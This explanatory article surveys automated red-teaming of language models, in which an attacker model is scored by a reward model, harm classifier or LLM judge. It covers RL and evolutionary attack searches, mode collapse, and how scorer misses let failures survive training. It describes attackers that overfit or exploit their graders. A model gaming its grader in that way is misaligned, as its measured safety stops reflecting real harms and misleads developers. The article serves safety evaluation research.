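# What automated red-teaming finds and misses when a reward model is the judge

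## How does a reward model become the judge in automated red-teaming?

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. For a language model, this involves writing prompts that might lead it to produce harmful text, reading its responses, and usually training it afterwards to stop producing such text. At first people did all of this by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the larger early efforts, in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on chat models built by the AI company Anthropic. Their pay alone came to at least $60,000. About 50 of the workers wrote some 80% of the attacks.

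In automated red-teaming, an attacker, usually a second language model, writes prompts for the target model, which is the one under test. This makes it easy to produce prompts in large numbers. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) sampled half a million questions as a starting point. People can't read the replies to that many questions, so an automatic scorer has to decide which replies count as failures. Developers often already have a candidate scorer in the reward model they used to train their chatbot.

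### The oracle problem

Software engineers have had this difficulty for decades. A test oracle is a procedure that tells a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour, and the difficulty of supplying one is called the "oracle problem". In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) note that nearly forty years of research had produced good ways to generate test inputs automatically, but that none of these helps to check whether the output is right.

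Some software failures are easy to detect automatically. If a program is supposed to square its input, a test can square the same input and compare the results. A crash shows that something went wrong, even without a specification. Chatbot replies are usually harder to check, because no formula gives the acceptable answers to a question about medication, and a harmful answer doesn't crash the program.

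Barr and colleagues measure an oracle against the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is acceptable, and complete if it accepts everything that is acceptable. In red-teaming, an unsound scorer misses real failures, and an incomplete one raises false alarms by flagging acceptable replies. In general, an oracle cannot be both sound and complete.

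When no automatic oracle is adequate, testers rely on human judgment. But people often disagree about whether an attack has elicited harmful text, so a scorer trained on their judgments has no single standard to learn. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate the success of 1,000 of their attacks on a five-point scale. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker, measured by Fleiss's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would give), was 0.32. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49.

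### Training a reward model

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. The raw material is comparisons: a prompt $x$, two replies $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a record of which reply a rater preferred. The reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model connects these numbers to the comparisons:

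$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the loss for each comparison as $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen reply and $y_r$ the rejected one.

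This loss depends only on differences between the scores of replies to the same prompt. Adding 10 points to the score of every reply to one prompt would not change the loss, so the loss does not guarantee that a score of −1 on one prompt is as bad as a score of −1 on another. This is harmless when training a chatbot, because the chatbot only chooses among replies to a prompt that somebody else has picked. An attacker chooses among prompts, so red-teaming relies on scores being comparable across prompts. They probably are to some extent, because a single network produces all of them.

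The last stage of RLHF uses the reward model to train the chatbot, which is called the policy, $\pi$. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

### Kinds of scorer, and one sign for all of them

The scorer can also be a harm classifier or an LLM judge instead of a reward model in this strict sense. A harm classifier, such as Meta's widely used Llama Guard, learns from labels on single texts and returns the probability that a text is harmful. An LLM judge is a general language model with grading instructions. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ask such a judge a new yes/no question for each attack goal and use the probability of "yes"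 as the grade. When the goal is unsafe content, they average this grade with the output of OpenAI's moderation classifier.

Finally, the scorer can be an ordinary program. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (2026) detect leaked system prompts by looking for eight-token sequences that match a set of reference prompts. They use LLM judges for policy violations, which this kind of matching can't detect.

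LLM judges are common in recent work. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), all the rewards come from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which grades several aspects of a reply from 0 to 10. A formula then multiplies grades together, so an off-topic reply receives no reward, however harmful it is.

Papers use the term "reward model" loosely. In the safety experiments of Zheng and colleagues, it refers to a toxicity classifier's probability that a reply is safe. Pala, Toh and colleagues (2025), in *FERRET*, did train a reward model on comparisons, using 24,000 pairs that an LLM judge and Llama Guard had ranked. But they built it only for red-teaming, and a high score means more harm.

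To keep the signs straight, let $h(x,y)$ be a harm score that the attacker always tries to maximize.

| Scorer | Raw output | Harm score $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | a number, higher for preferred replies | $-r(x,y)$ |
| Harm classifier | probability that the text is harmful | that probability |
| LLM judge | a grade, or the probability of "yes" | the grade, reversed if high means safe |
| Program | match or no match | 1 or 0 |

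The minus sign in the first row is based on the assumption that a reply with a low reward is harmful, but the reply may just be bad in some other way, such as by being unhelpful. The preference model (another name for a reward model) of Ganguli and colleagues learned from comparisons of helpfulness as well as harmlessness, because a model can be harmless by never helping anyone.

For a similar reason, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* against simply giving the attacker the reverse of the target's reward. An attacker rewarded this way succeeds by making the target produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. They instead reward the attacker when the target complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

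### One turn of the loop

With a scorer in place, the search is a loop:

1. The attacker writes a prompt $x$.
2. The target model samples a reply $y$. Sampling is random, so the same prompt can work once and fail the next time.
3. The scorer takes in $x$ and $y$ and returns $h(x,y)$.
4. An update rule makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like the ones that scored high.

In the system that Liu and colleagues describe, the attacker writes 48 attacks per round, 12 for each of 4 goals, and a run lasts 50 rounds. The update compares each attack with the others on the same goal by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation plus a small constant. Attacks that score above their group's mean become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. If all 12 get the same score, the update skips the group. This is why Liu and colleagues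 want graded scores from their LLM judges. With pass-or-fail scores, a target that refuses everything would give the attacker no information about how to improve.

The usual objective for the attacker, here written $\rho$, is

$$\max_{\rho}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[h(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho \,\|\, \rho_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The expectation is the average harm score over the attacker's prompts and the target's replies. The second term is a penalty for diverging from a reference model $\rho_{\text{ref}}$, normally the attacker before training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\rho(x)/\rho_{\text{ref}}(x))$ over the trained attacker's prompts. A prompt that the trained attacker writes a thousand times as often as the reference model does adds about 6.9 to that average, weighted by how often the trained attacker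 writes it. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Perez and colleagues added the penalty to keep the attacker from collapsing onto a single high-scoring prompt. Paulus and colleagues use it to keep prompts close to readable text, which also makes the search easier. *Red-Bandit* (2025) drops the penalty to save computation. Zheng and colleagues instead measure drift from the previous round's attacker and add a separate reward for prompts unlike earlier ones.

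In theory, the objective has an exact solution. If $H(x)$ is the average harm score of the target's replies to $x$, the best attacker writes each prompt with probability proportional to $\rho_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{H(x)/\beta}$. A small $\beta$ concentrates the attacker on the highest-scoring prompts, while a large one keeps it close to its starting distribution. Because the solution depends on the harm score rather than actual harm, a high $H(x)$ gives a prompt more weight whether the target misbehaved or the scorer was wrong.

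### Ways of searching

The simplest alternative to reinforcement learning is sampling and filtering, which means generating many prompts, scoring all the replies, and keeping the prompts whose replies score above a threshold. The scorer is used only at the end, so it has no influence on what the attacker writes. An intermediate version feeds the surviving prompts back to the attacker, either as examples in its prompt or as fine-tuning data.

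Archive-based search borrows from evolutionary algorithms. *FERRET* builds on an earlier method called Rainbow Teaming and keeps a grid of prompts, with 11 risk categories on one axis and a set of attack styles on the other. Each iteration picks an existing prompt and a cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompt is weak. A language model rewrites the prompt several times to suit the cell's risk and style. The program discards versions that are too similar to the parent and sends the rest to the target model. It then drops any that miss the risk category, and if the highest-scoring remaining version beats the cell's current prompt, it replaces that prompt. Pala and colleagues ran this with Llama Guard, an LLM judge, a combination of the two, and their own reward model as the scorer, so the search doesn't depend much on the kind of score it uses. The grid keeps the attacks varied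 without a KL penalty.

Gradient-based attacks tune a string of tokens using the target model's gradients. Beutel and colleagues treat these attacks separately because the resulting text doesn't look like anything a real user would write.

The important difference here is how much each method depends on the scorer. Filtering uses it once per prompt. Reinforcement learning and archive search use it thousands of times, each time building on what it rewarded before.

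### An independent scorer, or the target's own reward model

The scorer may be built separately from the target, with other data and for another purpose, in which case its errors need not be related to the target's. It may also be the same reward model that trained the target. Training has then already pushed the policy towards replies with a high $r$, and the attacker searches for prompts where $r$ is still low. This search can find places where training failed by the reward model's own standard. But if the reward model scores a harmful reply as good, the target was rewarded for it in training and the attacker gets no reward for finding it. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls an imperfect reward model a potential "single point of failure".

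Judges vary in how independent they are of the target model. Perez and colleagues made their classifier by fine-tuning a smaller version of the language model they were testing. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) tried two LLM judges, one of which was the target model itself.

The Anthropic study is an early case of the shared arrangement, in which the same model helps make the chatbots less harmful and scores the attacks on them, although people wrote the attacks and no search optimized against the score. At every turn, crowdworkers saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues trained their preference model on the picks from attacks on one 52-billion-parameter model. They used it to rank sixteen candidate replies so that a "rejection sampling" chatbot could show the two least harmful, and to supply the reward for training the RLHF chatbots.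 They also used it to score the dialogues from all the models, giving each dialogue the score of its most harmful reply.

Ganguli and colleagues reported two measures of success, which did not quite agree. RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew according to the preference model's score, while the crowdworkers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. Those ratings were noisy, so they may have hidden a real trend. But the preference model's score is weak evidence on its own, because Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to raise it.

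*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a study at Meta, used reward model scores to select training data for both the attacker and the target. It trained the attacker on prompts whose replies scored below a threshold on a safety reward model, and fine-tuned the target on replies that scored well on both that model and a helpfulness reward model. After four rounds, 4.8% of replies on Meta's own test set were violations according to the safety reward model, compared with 31.4% for a version without the red-teaming. Human annotators judged 8.0% to be violations, compared with 17.2%. The violation rate therefore fell by 84.7% according to the reward model and 53.7% according to the humans.

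The reward model flagged more replies than the annotators did before the training and fewer after it, as would be expected if training had removed the failures it could detect and left others. But the evidence is mixed. The reward model also flagged fewer replies than the annotators did for ChatGPT and GPT-4, which it had no part in training, and on a second test set it still flagged more than they did after the four rounds (6.9% against 4.9%).

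## What failures does this kind of search find?

Perez and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 with a harm classifier as the scorer. Their target was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a chatbot DeepMind made by adding a hand-written prompt to a 280-billion-parameter language model. DeepMind trained Gopher on internet text and other sources without a reward model, so the scorer had not influenced the replies it judged.

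### Half a million questions

The first attacker was the same Gopher model with a different prompt, the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. A program cut off each continuation after its first question mark and kept 500,000 unique questions. The chatbot answered them all, and the scorer, a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher, estimated the probability that each reply was offensive. The scorer had been fine-tuned on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots. It flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%.

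The next attackers used these scores. One had five of the earlier questions in its prompt as examples, chosen with probability proportional to $e^{10r}$, where $r$ is the classifier's probability for the reply. A question with $r = 0.9$ was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with $r = 0.1$. Another attacker was a copy of Gopher fine-tuned on the questions that had worked. Reinforcement learning then started from that copy, with a reward of $-\log(1-r)$. This reward is 0.7 at $r = 0.5$ and 4.6 at $r = 0.99$, so it strongly favors questions whose replies get a probability close to 1.

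The model trained by reinforcement learning with the weakest KL penalty drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" and asked, in varying words, what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

Perez and colleagues sorted the 18,444 failing questions into 100 clusters and looked for phrases that often appeared in offensive replies. The chatbot went along with questions that had bad premises, such as what it would steal. It insulted people and answered some personal questions crudely. It also told a joke about dyslexic people that occurs 546 times in Gopher's training data. Some of the printed replies are mild. In one that many readers wouldn't call offensive, the chatbot picks invisibility as its superpower because it could then get away with things. Perez and colleagues chose examples that were fit to print, so the rest may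 be worse, but the 40% figure is still the classifier's count.

The search also found things that people had not, since 37 of the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies never occur in the human-written dataset. People tended to provoke the chatbot by being offensive themselves, but the automated search showed that harmless questions could also draw offensive replies. Of the questions people wrote, 36% were offensive, compared with 2.3% of the first attacker's and at most 19% under reinforcement learning.

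Perez and colleagues warn that classifiers of harmful text, which they use as the scorer, are often inaccurate or biased. They say a classifier that raises many false alarms should only pick out candidates for people or other classifiers to check. They consider misses "even worse", because a whole type of failure can go unnoticed. Lowering the threshold for calling a reply harmful reduces misses but adds false alarms. They don't expect the method to find everything and recommend it as a complement to manual testing.

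### Mode collapse

The run of "invisible" questions is an example of mode collapse, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning ends up producing variations on a few successful outputs. This is wasteful for red-teaming because the developer finds the same weakness thousands of times. And if the scorer is wrong about that kind of question, most of the reported failures are false alarms.

The attacker's objective only partly explains the collapse. Its exact solution favours high-scoring prompts. With a KL weight of $\beta = 0.05$, it multiplies the probability of a prompt with an average harm score $H(x)$ of 0.9, relative to one with an average of 0.7, by about 55. But two families of prompts with equal scores should keep the proportions they had in the reference model, and in practice one often disappears. This happens because the attacker learns only from prompts it has sampled. A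 family that gets ahead early makes up more of the next batch, earns more of the reward and grows again, until the attacker no longer samples the other.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) point out in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* that the usual objective does not reward prompts for novelty. Raising $\beta$ restores variety, but it also pulls the attacker towards the reference model, which may be bad at attacking. None of the values they tried produced an attacker that was both varied and effective.

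### Keeping the search varied

Their own solution is to pay for novelty. In the notation used above, the attacker maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(y) - \lambda_0 \log \rho(x) + \lambda_1 B_1(x) + \lambda_2 B_2(x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $h(y)$ is a toxicity classifier's score for the reply alone. The term with $\lambda_0$ rewards randomness. $B_1$ falls when a prompt shares word sequences with earlier prompts, and $B_2$ falls when its meaning is close to theirs, as measured by a sentence-embedding model. The attacker therefore gets less reward each time it repeats a prompt.

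This attacker drew more toxic replies from two models fine-tuned to follow instructions than ordinary reinforcement learning did, and its prompts were more varied. Hong and colleagues then tried it on Llama 2 chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback and which had given no toxic replies to an existing set of test prompts. The attacker, a small model with 137 million parameters, found 196 prompts whose replies the classifier marked as toxic.

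The four replies that the paper prints from this experiment are muddled refusals. In one, Llama 2 tells the user that college football is not a real activity (51% toxic). In another, it says the user can't become a doctor because they are a language model (94%). The other two are somewhat demeaning, and one of them claims that a Chinese cook has no personal life (88%). A developer would want to know about these defects, but most are not toxicity. If the other finds are similar, the 196 prompts are better evidence of clumsy refusals, and of how the classifier behaves, than of hidden hostility in the model.

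*FERRET* keeps its attacks varied with a grid of prompts taken from *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024). In the original ten-by-ten grid, an LLM judge, Llama 2 70B, decides whether the target's reply to the new prompt or its reply to the current one is more unsafe. *Rainbow Teaming* repeats this comparison several times, swapping the order of the replies, and takes the majority verdict.

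They give two reasons for comparing replies instead of grading them. First, LLM judges agree with people more often on comparisons, which they expect to matter most when a search is optimizing against the judge. Second, once a prompt gets the top grade on a fixed scale, the search can't score a better one any higher.

After 2,000 iterations of the search, GPT-4, which had no part in it, judged about 92% of the prompts in the grid successful against Llama 2 chat 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against two less guarded models. These figures cover only the 100 prompts that survived, not all those tried, so they can't be compared with the 3.7% and 40% of Perez and colleagues. The grid alone did not prevent repetition. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed a filter that discards rewrites too similar to their parent, success rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of overlap between the prompts nearly doubled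 because the search copied its best prompts from cell to cell.

The number of failures found also depended on the judge. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search on 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, producing 1,000 prompts. Llama Guard labeled 66 prompts successful, covering 41 of the requests, while the benchmark's own classifier labeled 8 successful, covering 7. In a separate cybersecurity test, an automatic tool labeled every prompt in the final grids successful, while human experts put the success rate between 80% and 94%, depending on the target.

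In *FERRET*, Pala and colleagues compared their four scorers with their own version of Rainbow Teaming in attacks on Llama 2 chat 7B. Their version of Rainbow Teaming made one rewrite at a time and used a smaller judge.

| What chose the prompts | Success according to Llama Guard 2 | Success according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming with a small LLM judge | 49% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 100% | 78% |
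| LLM judge | 97% | 75% |
| LLM judge, then Llama Guard 2 | 94% | 91% |
| Reward model | 95% | 95% |

Llama Guard 2 counts a reply only if it violates the risk category of its cell, while GPT-4 counts any unsafe reply. This helps explain the low figure for Rainbow Teaming, whose prompts often drifted into the wrong category. In the second row, Llama Guard 2 chose the prompts and judged all of them successful, but GPT-4 rejected more than a fifth. Pala and colleagues suspect that the search was overfitting to its scorer. Beutel and colleagues likewise warn that an attacker may get credit for finding weaknesses in the grader.

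The reward model had the highest success rate when GPT-4 was the evaluator, although it had learned from rankings by the LLM judge and Llama Guard 2. Its advantage was not consistent, however. Against Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 judged 89% of its prompts successful, the same as for the LLM judge and slightly below the 90% for Rainbow Teaming. The reward model saved time mainly in the early stages. It reached 75% success, as judged by Llama Guard 2, in 112 minutes, compared with 202 for Rainbow Teaming with a category filter. The gap was smaller at 90% success (299 minutes against 352).

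### Attackers from 2025 and 2026

More recent systems try to prevent collapse by changing the target during the search. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama Guard 2 as the scorer.

Every so often, the program fine-tunes the target to refuse the prompts found so far and resets the attacker to its untrained state. Those prompts no longer earn a reward, so the attacker has to find different ones.

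Yun and colleagues added this to an attacker of the kind that Lee and colleagues had built in 2024 with generative flow networks. Such an attacker doesn't try to maximize the score. Its training minimizes

$$\big(\log \rho(x) + \log Z - \log R(x)\big)^2, \qquad R(x) = \rho_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{H(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is a learned constant. The loss is zero for every prompt only when $\rho(x) = R(x)/Z$, which is the exact solution of the usual objective. In theory, then, the attacker should cover every family of harmful prompts in the right proportion. In practice it still got stuck, and the three prompts that Yun and colleagues print from it all ask how to find out where somebody lives.

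They compared the two versions by training a target on the prompts from each and attacking it with the other. The original attacker succeeded 0.07% of the time against the target trained on the new attacker's prompts. The new attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time against the target trained on the original's prompts, and it needed only 6% more computation. Llama Guard 2 both supplied the reward and scored the attacks as successes or failures, so the comparison shows wider coverage only of the harms Llama Guard 2 detects.

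Self-play trains the attacker and the target together. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both parts and a reward model or harm classifier determines the winner. As in the game of Paulus and colleagues, the attacker can also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request, so the search can find unnecessary refusals as well as harmful responses. Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more varied than those of an attacker facing a fixed target, whose attacks drifted towards a few themes such as disinformation campaigns.

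The paper also proves a safety guarantee for an idealized version of the game, in which the defender maximizes the score $r$, the attacker minimizes it, and a plain refusal scores zero. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt brought the score below that average, the attacker would switch to it, and the game would not be at equilibrium. Every prompt must therefore get a reply that scores at least zero. The guarantee covers only the reward model's score, so a reply can still be harmful if the reward model scores it highly.

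Self-RedTeam reduced attack success by up to 95% across 14 benchmarks on models that already had safety training. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports smaller reductions for one 7-billion-parameter model, using figures from Paulus and colleagues. Self-RedTeam cut attack success on that model from 85.9% to 41.1% on one benchmark, but only from 18.8% to 16.8% on another.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which updates the attacker by comparing each attack with others on the same goal. GPT-4.1 was both the judge and the target, but a separate classifier measured the results. The best attacker, which could use up to five turns of conversation, succeeded on 90% to 91% of the test goals but settled on a narrow set of framings. Two techniques for keeping its word choices random did little to help, since an attacker can vary its wording and still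 use the same strategy every time.

Evolutionary searches also converge on similar prompts. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, group similar prompts into "species" and use these groups to choose the parents of new prompts. Their score is OpenAI's moderation score for one category, illicit activity. They tested four ways of forming species, with ten runs of 2,000 prompts each. The median score of the top 50 prompts ranged from 0.63 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 without species, but the runs varied too much to show which method was best. In every configuration, the top prompts became more alike as their scores rose. In one configuration, 34 of the 70 highest-scoring ungrouped prompts descended from a single starting prompt about attacking databases.

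*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) searches over attack programs instead of prompts. A coding agent repeatedly edits the program that writes the attacks and keeps an edit if the overall score improves. An attack succeeds if at least two of three LLM judges from different companies call the reply harmful. Success accounts for 60% of the score, and the rest rewards variety, novelty and coverage of categories and targets. On models that the search had not used, the resulting prompts succeeded 17 percentage points more often than the best existing set.

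Gautam and colleagues first had to correct how their judges scored replies. They checked the judges against 1,100 human-labelled replies and found that, under the original grading instructions, the judges mistook discussing a harmful topic for helping someone do harm. New instructions raised average precision from 66.5% to 91.3% but lowered recall from 90.6% to 86.0%. Without this change, about a third of the replies flagged on such data would have been false alarms.

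### What the finds have in common

Most of these failures are rare under ordinary use. The chatbot that Perez and colleagues tested gave acceptable replies to more than 96% of simple questions, according to the classifier, and Llama 2 chat had no recorded failures on standard prompts before the search began. Rare failures still matter for a widely used product, since a 3.7% failure rate means 37,000 bad replies per million. But none of these experiments measured how often real users run into the failures, and prompts that an attacker has tuned over thousands of steps may never occur in normal conversation.

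The failures are also fairly easy to recognize in a single exchange. A scorer can spot an insult or instructions for a crime without knowing what happens afterwards. But people disagree about borderline cases. When Samvelyan and colleagues had people label 100 replies, two people agreed 83% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time.

Finally, the failures belong to categories that the scorer was built to detect. Perez and colleagues checked the replies to the same half million questions in two ways. A classifier found offensive language, and a program that looked for 13 consecutive words from the training data found them in 1,709 replies. In 821 of those, the passage occurred only once in the training data. A search rewarded for offensiveness would not have targeted these leaks.

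Searches with other judges found other kinds of failure. Perez and colleagues generated 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, and a pattern-matching program found phone numbers in 3,206 of the replies. Some were real numbers for suicide helplines or hospitals, which the chatbot gave out in the wrong context. When Samvelyan and colleagues switched to a judge that compared the target's answers with those of a larger model, the same search produced trivia questions that the target got wrong.

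### Why not just filter the replies?

*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) objects to this dependence on the scorer. If a developer already has a classifier that recognizes the failures, red-teaming adds little, because the developer could use the classifier to filter the model's outputs. Such a filter would have blocked all 18,444 offensive replies from Perez and colleagues' chatbot without any search.

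Hong and colleagues argue that filtering takes too much computation, because the model may have to generate several replies before one passes, and perhaps none will. This argument is not very convincing, because the system can show a standard refusal instead of trying again. Some of the remedies Perez and colleagues suggest are themselves filters, such as blocking certain phrases or giving a fixed response when a user asks for a quotation.

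A scorer can be accurate enough for a search but too inaccurate for a filter. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful in normal use, fewer than 2% of the replies it blocks will be harmful, and users will lose one good reply in twenty. If an attacker has raised the share of harmful replies to 40%, about 92% of the replies it flags will be harmful. People can also check what a search finds before acting on it, while a filter has to block or allow each reply immediately.

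The search can also show why a model fails. Perez and colleagues traced the joke about dyslexic people to the training data, where a developer could delete it. They also found that the chatbot was offensive about some groups more often than others, and suspected that its prompt was the cause. A filter would hide the worst replies about those groups without fixing the cause, and it might block discussion of some groups more often than others.

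The prompts found this way can then serve as training data. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 chat 7B to refuse prompts from 12 of their grids and tested it on three others. The attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model, the success rate still reached 39%, so the training had not removed the weakness. Such training is still useful for models with downloadable weights, because it changes the model itself, and users who run the model privately can leave out a separate filter.

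The filtering objection depends largely on whether such training also fixes failures that the classifier would have missed. The fine-tuned model did resist a different attack method, whose success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 14% to zero. But Llama Guard scored that test, so the result doesn't show whether the training also reduces harms that Llama Guard fails to recognize.

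## Which failures can the scorer not reveal?

How the search handles a reply depends on whether the reply is a real failure and whether the scorer flags it, which gives four cases.

| | Scorer flags the reply | Scorer passes the reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Real failure** | Caught failure: the attacker earns a reward | Miss: the attacker earns nothing |
| **Acceptable reply** | False alarm: the attacker earns a reward | Correct pass: the attacker earns nothing |

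The attacker gets the same reward for eliciting a failure the scorer misses as for eliciting a good answer, so the reward doesn't steer it toward more failures of that kind. The developer won't notice these failures unless someone reads the replies that passed.

### What the measured failure rate contains

Suppose that a share $t$ of the target's replies are real failures. The scorer flags a share $q$ of these, which is its recall, and a share $f$ of the acceptable replies, which is its false-alarm rate. The measured failure rate $m$ is the share of all replies that the scorer flags:

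$$m = q\,t + f\,(1-t) = f + (q-f)\,t$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this equation to LLM judges and solves it for the true rate, $t = (m-f)/(q-f)$. Estimating $q$ and $f$ requires replies whose correct labels are known, and a search doesn't supply those labels.

Real classifiers can be far from $m = t$. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven harm classifiers in *Who Judges the Judges?*, using about 35,000 Chinese-language replies that four chatbots wrote in response to disguised harmful requests. About 20% of the replies were unsafe according to the reference labels. The last column below applies the equation to four of the classifiers.

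| Harm classifier | Recall | False-alarm rate | Measured rate when the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 15% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 23% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 64% |

YuFeng-XGuard comes closest to the true rate, but only because its errors nearly cancel. It misses more than a third of the unsafe replies and wrongly flags almost as many acceptable ones. PolyGuard flags a larger share of acceptable replies than of unsafe ones, so $q-f$ is negative and its measured rate would fall if real failures became more common. An attacker rewarded by PolyGuard on replies like these would earn more reward by getting acceptable answers than unsafe ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula for the true rate assumes $q > f$, which isn't true for PolyGuard. Several language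 models produced the reference labels and three experts checked only samples, so errors that the models shared may remain.

A measured failure rate of zero is especially easy to misread. Perez and colleagues write that if no test case elicits harmful behavior, the risk is likely to be low on the kind of prompts tested. That is reasonable if the scorer has some chance of catching each failure. For example, if that chance is 20%, finding no flags in 10,000 independent replies would make a true failure rate above about 0.15% unlikely.

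*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an LLM judge used on transaction agents in production, is more pessimistic. The judge's recall was about 0.2, and it reported no defects on one dataset. The paper concludes that the true defect rate cannot be inferred from a reported rate near zero. The two views are compatible because the paper's recall figure counts patterns of failure, not individual replies. If a judge always misses four patterns out of five, it will report zero defects for a system that has only those four, however many replies it grades.

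### Why more searching does not help

A longer search can overcome random misses. Suppose a scorer flags each harmful reply of a certain kind with a probability of 20%. If the attacker gets ten such replies, the chance of at least one flag is 89%. That flag rewards the attacker, which will then write more prompts of that kind. But if the scorer never flags that kind of harm, the attacker gets no reward for finding it, however many replies it collects.

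Red-teaming may also miss a failure because the developer set the threshold too high. If the threshold is 0.5, a harmful reply that scores 0.4 doesn't count as a failure, though an attacker rewarded with the raw score still gets some reward for it. Lowering the threshold would reveal this failure. But if a harmful reply gets the same score as a polite refusal, no threshold can separate them.

Optimization makes such failures harder to find by accident. In the exact solution given earlier, with $\beta = 0.05$, training raises the probability of a prompt with an average harm score of 0.9, relative to one with a score of zero, by a factor of about 66 million, even if both lead to equally harmful replies. The untrained attacker would produce the zero-scoring prompt more often than the trained attacker would, so someone reading random transcripts would be more likely to notice such a failure before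 training than after it.

### Two sources of failure in a trained policy

When the scorer is the reward model used to train the target, one possible explanation for a harmful reply is that the target hasn't fully learned to give the replies that the reward model scores highly. For example, the reward model might give a refusal 2 points and a harmful answer −3, but the target still gives the harmful answer because training included few similar prompts. The search can find this failure because the score is low, and further training should reduce it.

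The other explanation is that the reward model scores the wrong reply higher. If it scores the refusal at −1 and the harmful answer at 3, a well-trained policy gives the harmful answer and the search does not flag it. Further training makes the problem worse. Liang and colleagues therefore set out to repair the reward model as well as the policy.

The search therefore finds mainly failures of incomplete training, with some exceptions. The reward model's training loss compares only replies to the same prompt, so the model may give every reply to some prompts a low score. If it scores a refusal −4 and a harmful answer −2, it ranks the harmful answer higher, but −2 may still be low enough to count as a failure. The developer would then learn about the problem, but training the policy on that prompt with the same reward model would reinforce the harmful answer.

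### How training can lower recall

In a hypothetical example, a policy gives 10,000 harmful replies to a large set of prompts, and its reward model flags 8,000 of them, a recall of 80%. Training against the reward model then removes 95% of the flagged failures and none of the 2,000 it missed.

The reward model now flags 400 failures, 95% fewer than before. But the 2,000 it never flagged remain, so the real total is 2,400, a fall of 76%. Recall has dropped to 400 out of 2,400, or about 17%, even though the reward model hasn't changed, because training removed most of the failures it could detect and left the rest.

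The example assumes that the prompts and the reward model stay the same and that an acceptable reply replaces every removed failure. It also leaves out false alarms, which would add to the measured count both before and after training. The assumption about replacements matters most because training rewards any reply that the reward model scores well, so the policy might replace an open insult with a polite reply that is just as harmful. But training might also generalize and reduce harms that the reward model doesn't recognize.

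| What happens to unflagged failures | Unflagged after training | Real failures after training | Fall in real failures | Recall after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They stay the same | 2,000 | 2,400 | 76% | 17% |
| One in ten removed failures returns in an unflagged form | 2,760 | 3,160 | 68% | 13% |
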